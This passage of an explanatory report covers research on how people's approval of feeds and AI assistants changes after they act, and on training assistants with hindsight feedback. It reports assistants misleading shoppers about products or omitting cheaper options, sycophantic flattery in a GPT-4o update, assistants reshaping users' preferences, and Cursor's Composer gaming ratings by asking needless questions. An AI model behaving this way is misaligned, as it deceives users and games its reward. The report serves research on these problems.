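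People were also fairly realistic about their future use. Those with neither treatment underestimated it by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even after a reminder of their recent use. If people are equally realistic about single visits to a platform, a fall in visits could be a useful warning of the kind that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they studied. This is much higher than the 16% reduction from the limits because it includes the effects of habit. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day, which the researchers assume was all the use caused by self-control problems in that period. In their model, an extra minute a day in one three-week period adds about a third of a minute a day in the next, and the effects build up until each extra minute has become about two. Permanently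 removing self-control problems would therefore cut 48 of the 153 minutes of daily use, or 31%.

The experiment measured the reduction from the limits, but the 31% estimate depends on the model. If habits work as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits and payments. The participants were also volunteers in the first months of the pandemic. The estimate was higher under most of the researchers' alternative assumptions, and when they weighted the sample to resemble American adults.

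Even if the 31% is right, the loss to each person may be small. People gave up more than a third of their use for $2.50 an hour, so they can't have valued those hours very highly, but the use they would have preferred to avoid was still nearly worth the time it took. The estimated loss is about 22 cents a day, excluding any effects that build up over time. Both treatments reduced participants' scores on a scale of phone addiction. The bonus slightly improved well-being, mainly through better concentration, while the limits had no statistically significant effect on it.

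### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform could also ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues had 806 Twitter users rate the first ten posts the engagement algorithm chose for them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. Users liked the algorithm's posts 0.06 standard deviations more overall, but liked its political posts 0.18 standard deviations less. The algorithm's posts also contained more anger and more hostility toward political opponents.

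The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten posts that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility toward the user's own side fell, while hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. The simulation drew on only about twenty posts per user, half of them already selected for engagement, so a real platform might find more civil posts by opponents that users would want to see.

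In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on a live short-video service run by the Chinese company Kuaishou. The service sometimes asked viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the researchers trained its ranking system partly on the answers. The question appeared on about 0.5% of views, and viewers answered it less than 2% of the time, so the system received less than one answer per 10,000 views.

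In a seven-day test in two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.5% to 0.9%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% to 1.1%, and watch time rose by about 0.5%. These results suggest that what people say and what they do need not conflict. But the question appeared while the video was playing, and someone who is up too late can honestly say she is satisfied with every video and still wish she had gone to bed. As evidence that the answers were valid, Li and colleagues showed that satisfied viewers also engaged more, but a platform would learn nothing new from answers that always agreed with engagement.

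Pinterest, where people save images and ideas, tried using return visits instead of questions. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test that year with about 12 million users in each group. It found that training the system to predict which items people would come back to increased clicks on revisited items by 0.95% to 1.42%. Returning to an item is more deliberate than failing to scroll past it, but people can also return out of habit.

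Ranking by what researchers consider good for society is a different goal. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, comparing five new ranking methods with the platforms' own over six months. Taken together, the new methods reduced political polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, so a feed can achieve a worthwhile social aim without being the one its users would choose.

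Kleinberg and colleagues propose using surveys to work out when platforms can rely on engagement. If changes that lengthen sessions also tend to raise satisfaction for one type of content, a platform could keep maximizing engagement for that type and rely on it less for others. This would make good use of a few survey answers, provided the questions capture what people want on reflection.

### Are stated preferences only aspirations?

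Someone who says what she wants to see may be describing who she would like to be, or who she thinks a researcher would approve of. If she asks for long articles on foreign policy but never opens them, a platform that followed her request would give her a feed she doesn't use. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found some sign of this among young adults who put together their own news feeds. They said they wanted politically diverse perspectives, but their feeds did not clearly reflect this. Still, their choices differed from the engagement-maximizing feed more than a random selection did, so engagement was a poor guide to what they chose deliberately.

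Stated preferences aren't always flattering, either. Milli and colleagues' participants asked for fewer posts from political opponents but not for less hostility toward them, which people would be unlikely to say to impress a researcher. Aspirations can also be sincere. A person who wants to read more and scroll less may endorse that wish even if she rarely manages it, and the dispute is over whether that failure shows what she endorses.

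The best way to answer the objection is to see whether people will give something up for what they say they want. Allcott and colleagues' participants paid for limits and kept them. But the surveys had encouraged them to choose limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect that offering the feature without that encouragement would have had less effect.

Participants also didn't follow their limits strictly. The limits they set on Facebook, browsers, YouTube and Instagram would have cut their earlier use by about 44 minutes a day, twice the reduction they achieved on all six apps. They fell short mainly because they often gave themselves extra time. Some extensions were probably the lapses the limits were meant to prevent, and others may have been sensible exceptions, such as finishing a conversation with a friend. Phone Dashboard recorded which app was open but not what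 people were doing in it, so its data can't separate the two.

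## How judgments of AI help change after people act on it

A record of phone use doesn't show what the person thought of it, but developers of AI assistants can ask users directly what they thought of the help, for example with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Ratings given during or right after a conversation are called interaction-time feedback. People usually give them before acting on the help, and they may judge the same help differently afterwards.

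### Three reasons for a change of rating

Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister and asks an AI assistant that night to draft an angry message. She gives the draft a thumbs up and sends it, which brings her 5 units of relief. The message does 8 units of harm to the relationship, and the next morning she would give the draft a thumbs down. The table shows three possible reasons for the change.

| Reason for the change | Harm as she weighed it at night | Value at night | Value in the morning |
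|---|---|---|---|
| New information | 2, because she expected her sister to laugh it off | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Changed state | 2, because she was too angry to care about the relationship | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Present bias (β = 0.5) | 4, because the harm would come later | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

Only present bias is what economists call time inconsistency. In the other cases, she has learned something or calmed down. (If she assumed at night that she still wouldn't care in the morning, that was projection bias.) A developer who saw only the two ratings couldn't tell which explanation was right.

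Why her rating changed affects how much weight the second one deserves. If she has learned how her sister reacted, her morning rating is better informed, although the draft may have been reasonable given what she knew at night. If her mood has changed, the developer needs a reason to trust her calm judgment over her angry one. If she was present-biased, favoring the morning rating means adopting the long-run criterion.

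Even by that criterion, the morning rating could mislead, because the relief has passed by then. If the message had done only 3 units of harm, it would have been worth sending (5 − 3 = 2), but she might still regret it if last night's relief no longer mattered to her.

To isolate present bias, a researcher would have to change only the timing and keep the user's information and mood the same. One way is to ask her at night whether she would still approve the draft if the relief and the harm both came a week later. Studies of AI assistants have mostly compared ratings without such a test, so they can show that judgments change but not that present bias is the cause.

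### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion:

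- Reality distortion: the assistant confirms a doubtful belief, for example that neighbors are spying on the user.
- Value judgment distortion: the user relies on the assistant for moral verdicts, such as whether her partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending messages exactly as the assistant wrote them.

One Claude model filtered out conversations such as routine coding help, and a more capable one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it allows a mild case to be graded as moderate, and the researchers' main comparisons depend on that distinction.

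Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of 563,612 that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than that, and this held for all three kinds of distortion and across topics. This shows that the potential for distortion didn't put users off, but it doesn't show that users liked the conversations because of it, since nobody knows how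 the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

Such ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train a preference model, which then scores an assistant's answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit these behaviors. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common the behaviors were. The model therefore didn't reward them as strongly as raw user ratings might, but it didn't discourage them either.

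The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had happened. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for relatives or romantic interests, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Approval was well below average in conversations where users had acted against their own values or adopted values they later disowned.

The low ratings for conversations in which users acted on an assistant's help are partly a result of how the researchers defined a distorted action. They counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret or resentment, or recognized that it didn't reflect her own judgment. A user who sent the draft and was delighted with the result didn't count. The study also compared different conversations, not one person's earlier and later ratings. For both reasons, it doesn't show that people approve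 of an assistant's help until they act on it.

By contrast, approval was above average among users who adopted false beliefs about conspiracies or hidden surveillance and appeared to act on them by ending relationships or confronting people. Most kept the belief and expressed no regret, even though some had lost money or become isolated. The definition may have contributed to the high approval too, since grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" could count as evidence that someone had adopted a belief.

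In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations (about 720) showed signs of an adopted false belief, and 0.018% (about 270) showed signs of a regretted action. Among the rated conversations, adopted false beliefs peaked at about 1% in August 2025, or roughly 430 of that month's 42,857, and regretted actions were rarer. None of these figures include users who regretted something but never told Claude.

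False beliefs that persist can prevent later ratings from correcting earlier ones. Someone who thinks her family is plotting against her may treat their distress as further proof. She endorses her conversation with the AI after living with its consequences, but her endorsement depends on a mistake about the facts. Bernheim and Taubinsky's conditions would allow an observer to disregard her endorsement if she would judge the conversation differently once she understood what had happened. The observer would have to establish the facts independently, because her ratings would not reveal the error.

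### Asking the same people twice

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the same conversation at two different times. For two weeks, eight people used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as usual with a browser extension called BITE installed. After a conversation about an everyday topic such as shopping, travel or homework, BITE prompted them to rate it on five-point scales. It prompted them again if they later opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation.

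BITE recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them again, on average 44 hours after their first rating. The table shows how many ratings changed.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

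On every measure, more opinions worsened than improved, but this is very weak evidence that the same would happen with other users. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and barely so. With five independent tests, there would be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if nothing had really changed. There also seems to have been little data. The p-value for clarity was 0.068, but it would have been tiny if 29 independent ratings had all moved in the same direction. This suggests that the test compared people instead of individual ratings, and that only a few people changed their opinion.

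The study also had no comparison group that rated conversations twice without receiving a related email. Ratings that start at the top of a five-point scale can only stay the same or fall. An email about a trip doesn't prove that the person acted on the assistant's travel advice. Homework was the subject of 69% of the conversations. The questions may also have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the assistant praised her.

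The interviews are more useful for understanding why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Another raised his ratings for accuracy and relevance after consulting several research papers. Both had new information, so their later ratings deserve more weight as judgments of accuracy, and neither case is evidence of present bias.

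### Following advice without feeling better

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tracked people whether or not they had regrets. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal matter (health, career or relationships) or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, they asked what participants had done.

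| | Personal advice | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Well-being straight afterwards | Slightly lower than in the hobby group | |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | No detectable difference | |

Participants followed advice more often when the chatbot had their personal details (77.7% versus 73.6%). More than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high.

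Acting on advice days later is better evidence of endorsement than a thumbs up, because the person has had time to reconsider. But people reported their own actions, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The hobby group shows that people follow much of a chatbot's advice even when they didn't come to it for help with a problem.

The follow-up survey included the question, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but the gap was just as large in the hobby group. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is. Feeling better is also different from endorsement, since someone who leaves a bad relationship may be miserable three weeks later and still be sure she was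 right.

The average results don't suggest widespread harm, but the researchers' software replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, so the trial didn't test the effects of bad advice. Without the software, about 1% of participants would have received at least one such reply.

### When people keep using the assistant

It takes more than one conversation to show how opinions change with familiarity. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions acted like a friend, with jokes and apparent emotion, and others were cold and formal.

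After the first session, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the versions and stayed stable. Participants were growing used to the friendliness, which is a change of taste. Present bias can't easily explain the trend, because participants gave every rating right after a conversation.

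A developer who relied on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy a friendly assistant after a month. Participants also became sadder each week about conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the friendlier versions. Someone may want to keep talking to an assistant she enjoys less than before, so continued use is poor evidence that she endorses it.

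Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, didn't lose its appeal in the same way. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans that compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, one that challenged users, and no AI. Participants consistently found the sycophantic assistant more helpful and understanding than the neutral one. Yet those who used it were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), although they spent as much time with other people.

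The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure. If it is real, later ratings have a weakness, because people can't blame an assistant for a downside they don't connect with it. Each participant in the trial used only one kind of assistant, so they couldn't compare it with the others. In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three kinds, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose without knowing about any effect on their social lives, so their choice doesn't show whether they would accept that downside.

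*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, analyzes a 21-day study of 52 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, and reports no correlation between their preferences and their well-being. This also suggests that liking an assistant doesn't always mean benefiting from it, but with so few people, the analysis could easily have missed a modest link.

Repeated use can also change ratings regardless of what the assistant does. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Only some versions of the chatbot adapted to the user's personal information. Changes in how useful, competent and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on this personalization. Without a comparison group, a researcher who saw ratings change over a week could easily misidentify the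 cause.

Trials with comparison groups have a different drawback. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that participants who know researchers are recording them, and who talk to a chatbot on a fixed schedule, may behave differently from ordinary users. Trial participants also rated every session, including those about problems they might never have taken to a chatbot. The people who rated Claude used it for their own reasons, but they chose which conversations to rate and probably favored those that had gone very well or very badly.

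## Training AI assistants on hindsight feedback

Developers use ratings to shape an assistant's behavior through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a reward model to give the preferred response in each pair a higher score. In the standard formula, a rater prefers a response that scores d points higher than the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 88% for a 2-point lead. The assistant then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

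A rater who judges advice before anyone acts on it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences that guess. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. There is a 20% chance that the set on offer has 8K, and a set is worth 1 to her with 8K and −1 without. If the assistant tells her the truth, she expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 from buying, so she buys nothing and gets 0. If it says the set has 8K and she is 95% sure of it, she expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. She gives the assistant a high rating, buys the set, and on average gets −0.6. Training on her rating would make the false answer more likely.

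Something similar may have contributed to a failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the users who tried it before release liked it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

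### Showing raters what happens next

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating later in the process. Their method, hindsight simulation, has five steps:

1. A user asks the assistant for advice.
2. The user, or a language model playing the user, makes a decision.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the user's needs.
4. A person or a language model rates the assistant after seeing that outcome.
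5. The developer trains the assistant on these ratings, as in ordinary RLHF.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Foresight value is how well the user expects things to go. Hindsight value is how well they go in the simulation. In slightly simplified notation:

Foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

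Here s is the true state of affairs, such as the television's resolution, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. U is the utility she can expect given both, since z affects what she does. The two lines differ only in where s comes from, which is the user's beliefs, b, in the first and the simulator, P, in the second. The assistant can distort b, but the simulator's information, w, need not include anything the assistant said.

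An imperfect simulator can therefore still help. Suppose it wrongly estimates the chance of 8K at 40%. Buying the television then has a simulated value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, no matter how enthusiastically the assistant described it. Buying nothing is still better, so the truthful answer gets a higher reward.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes, but errors in the simulator can still make training reward bad advice. If the simulator put the chance of 8K at 60%, buying would have a simulated value of 0.2. The truthful answer would still lead the shopper to buy nothing, so training would reward the assistant for talking her into the purchase. To prevent this, the simulator's errors must be too small to change which decision looks best.

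The simulation must also run long enough. Suppose each period brings a utility between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so total discounted utility is at most 10. A result in the paper implies that a rater who sees only the first ten periods could misjudge the difference between two pieces of advice by up to 3.5. If she sees fifty periods, she could be wrong by at most 0.05.

### The shopping experiment

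Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a shopping assistant. They trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and used a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, as the customer, the rater and the simulator. In each conversation, the customer chose among three products in one of ten categories. The assistant could see eight features of each product, though the listing sometimes left one unspecified, and the customer had to ask about them. The customer had one essential requirement and, in some versions, also wanted the lowest price.

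To generate training data, the simulated customer visited two shops and said which assistant had served her better. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training. They measured the results by true utility, which is:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if she buys something that doesn't meet her requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest product that meets it, divided by the price she paid

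A customer who needs an 8K TV and pays $1,860 when one is available for $1,438 therefore scores 0.77. In one test with these prices, the assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that a $1,010 TV had 8K, although its listing didn't give the resolution, and she bought it. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback recommended the $1,438 TV.

The table gives average results for Llama-2-7B, trained with a reward model. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

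| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the first assistant were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been much better off buying nothing. The weaker simulator also removed most of the problem, as the theory predicts when errors are small. However, it is much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K than how someone will react to an angry message.

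In these tests, customers usually learned only about the product they had bought, and the assistant could exploit this. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer got the racks she wanted and could not know she had overpaid. Real users also seldom find out what would have happened with different advice.

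### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chose from set questions to ask the assistant about the products. They decided whether to buy, then rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers said whether they would keep or return the product, as a measure of regret.

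| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good. The differences in the other rows are large and very unlikely to be due to chance among these participants. But the study used only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten answers, took about five minutes, and cost participants no money. It is strong evidence that hindsight training worked for this task, but much weaker evidence that it would work for advice on careers or relationships.

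The results seem to extend a little beyond shopping. Hindsight training also raised true utility in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advising. On tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after ordinary training on shopping, and 0.50 after hindsight training on shopping.

The researchers also checked their simulated raters against people. In all ten scenarios, the language model picked the same shop as a majority of 30 participants. That is encouraging, but if the true rate of agreement were 90%, ten matches out of ten would still happen about 35% of the time.

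### False beliefs and conflicting selves

The shoppers' requirements never changed. Someone who needed 8K when she talked to the assistant still needed it when she learned what she had bought, so her second rating was better informed but reflected the same preferences. The experiment shows that hindsight can correct false beliefs, but it doesn't test what happens when a person wants different things at different times.

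For example, the angry message the woman sent her sister brought her 5 units of relief and did 8 units of harm. Suppose that, before she rated the draft that night, the assistant had shown her an accurate simulation of her sister's reaction.

| Why her rating would change by morning | Value at night | Value at night, after the simulation | Value in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
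| Changed state | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Present bias (β = 0.5) | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

The simulation changes her rating only if she was wrong about how her sister would react. If she was too angry to care, or gave the harm half weight because it would come later, she would still approve the draft. A simulated outcome and a real delay are therefore different kinds of hindsight. A developer could have someone else, who would be neither angry nor tempted, rate the simulated outcome, but the rating would then reflect that person's view of what relief and family peace are worth.

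### Judging advice by how it turned out

Even well-informed hindsight can be unfair to an assistant, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. How much this distorts training depends on the kind of rating. Suppose an assistant can give three kinds of advice, and every user accurately rates the outcome she gets.

| Advice | Possible outcomes | Average value | Thumbs up | Beats the safe advice |
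|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Always 5 | 5 | 100% | |
| Worthwhile gamble | 10 (90% of the time) or −10 | 8 | 90% | 90% of the time |
| Reckless gamble | 6 (90% of the time) or −100 | −4.6 | 90% | 90% of the time |

Thumbs-up ratings favor the safe advice over the worthwhile gamble, although the gamble is better on average. Comparisons between single outcomes lead to the opposite mistake, favoring the reckless gamble over the safe advice. Enough numerical ratings would avoid both errors. A simulator could also show each rater the whole range of outcomes, whereas a real user experiences only one.

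Raters may add errors of their own. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what anyone could have known at the time. Hindsight bias is thinking, once something has happened, that it was predictable. A user whose sister took offense might blame the assistant for not foreseeing it, even if most sisters would have laughed. Training on such ratings could teach an assistant to warn people about even unlikely problems. There was little room for these biases in the shopping experiment, because the assistant could usually find the correct answer in the product listing.

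Waiting longer doesn't necessarily produce a fairer judgment. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call for developers to offer a version of their assistants trained for users' long-term well-being, but they point out that people get used to changes in their lives. Someone who took an assistant's advice to accept a job with a long commute might regret it after a month and hardly notice the commute after a year. The developer has to decide which rating to use, and the user's having adapted to the commute doesn't show that the advice was good.

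People also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites evidence that this happens most often when initial preferences were weak or uncertain. People are likely to ask for advice in such cases, so some of their later approval may come from having made the choice rather than from how well it worked out.

### When the assistant changes the judge

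An assistant can also earn a good rating by changing what the user wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it finds that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to keep to her plan. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

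In a second example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He strongly opposes seeing them at first, but one exposure makes him want more. Each exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences and 100 by his new ones, so the total depends on which preferences the developer uses to judge the assistant.

| Preferences used | After one exposure | After three exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 | −300 |
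| Bob's at the time of each exposure | −100 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 300 |

The last row represents a purely retrospective rating. It rewards the assistant for converting Bob immediately, because his earlier objection doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF already resembles this standard, since people rate responses after reading them and a response can persuade them to approve of it. Delaying the rating can capture people's later resentment of clickbait they enjoyed at first, but it also gives an assistant more time and more incentive to change someone's preferences.

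An assistant judged by the user's initial preferences would try to keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already was one when the developer recorded his preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious standards allows the assistant to act only if no version of the person would be worse off than if it had done nothing. Like the Pareto criterion, this standard lets any one self block an action, and in Bob's case it leaves the assistant unable to act.

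Hindsight simulation has this problem too. Liang and colleagues assume that the user's underlying preferences are fixed, so their argument covers an assistant that misleads people about televisions but not one that changes what they want from a television. The assistant can benefit from changing the simulated user's preferences if the simulation allows them to change; otherwise, the simulation holds her to the preferences she started with.

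Kanwal and Tran propose limiting influence in several ways at once. They would require that people endorse what happened when they look back on it, but they add other conditions:

- The assistant should not increase conflict between a person's immediate wants and her longer-term commitments.
- It may shift her preferences only by a limited amount, and only at a limited speed, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
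- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

These conditions catch cases that a later rating misses. Bob endorses his conversion, but his beliefs have become less accurate. Alice's case is harder, because she may know all the facts and care less about her health. Suppose her concern for it would have slipped from 8 to 7 on a ten-point scale without the assistant, but falls to 3 with it. The assistant has shifted her preferences by 4 points, and the developer must decide whether that is too much. Kanwal and Tran's proposal makes such judgments explicit, but leaves open how large a shift to allow, how to measure preferences and what to compare the assistant with. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison in education, and accept that doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction.

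### Real ratings or simulated ones

Anderson and colleagues suggest asking consenting users, days or weeks later, how things turned out. Developers could use the answers first to evaluate assistants and then, if the answers prove valid, to train them. Real follow-ups and simulations have largely opposite strengths.

| | Delayed real ratings | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for each rating, and many users won't reply | Mostly computing time; Liang and colleagues needed a little over two days to generate a full set of comparisons |
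| Delay | Days, weeks or longer | None for the user |
| Privacy | The developer must link a conversation to the person's later life | Users can be invented |
| Attribution | Other events also affect how things turn out | The developer can change the advice and keep everything else the same |
| Main risk | Too few answers, from unrepresentative people | Outcomes that would never happen |

Anderson and colleagues also describe a compromise in which a developer collects a limited number of real outcomes and trains a model to predict them from the early part of a conversation. This would let the developer apply a few expensive ratings to many conversations, but the predictions would be only as good as the outcomes used to train the model.

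Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulated users become less realistic over long periods, can reproduce stereotypes, and can't reveal risks that are missing from the simulator's training data. Training a simulator on people's judgments can also make it less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) starts with models that predict outcomes well, then trains them on comparisons from a truthful judge using the standard RLHF formula. The training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occur, and more comparisons didn't help. An error this large could easily change which decision looks best, so a developer should check a simulator against real outcomes after any such training.

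Researchers have begun checking simulated users in this way. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) compares a simulated user's behavior with what the real user did, then revises the description that guides the simulation. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) finds that an assistant can learn useful ways of asking questions by training with imperfect simulated users. But real participants answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions. The simulation's simple model of impatience was not designed to capture this pattern.

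Another approach, described in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), uses the user's next message to reassess the model's response. If that message makes some words in the response look like a mistake, training makes those words less likely. This method uses real reactions and requires no survey, but users have usually not yet acted on the advice when they reply.

Developers have said more about their aims than their methods. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The Decoder reported that the company's test was whether people come back and feel they are making progress, of which the feeling of progress is better evidence of endorsement.

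In March 2026, the coding company Cursor described how it trains its assistant, Composer, on programmers' responses to its work, including whether they keep its edits. In a test on users, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Keeping an edit is a form of real hindsight, because a programmer can run the code and delete it if it fails. But according to daily.dev's summary, the assistant learned to avoid bad ratings by asking unnecessary questions instead of making edits. Waiting longer for the rating would not have prevented this, because programmers cannot reject an edit that the assistant never made.
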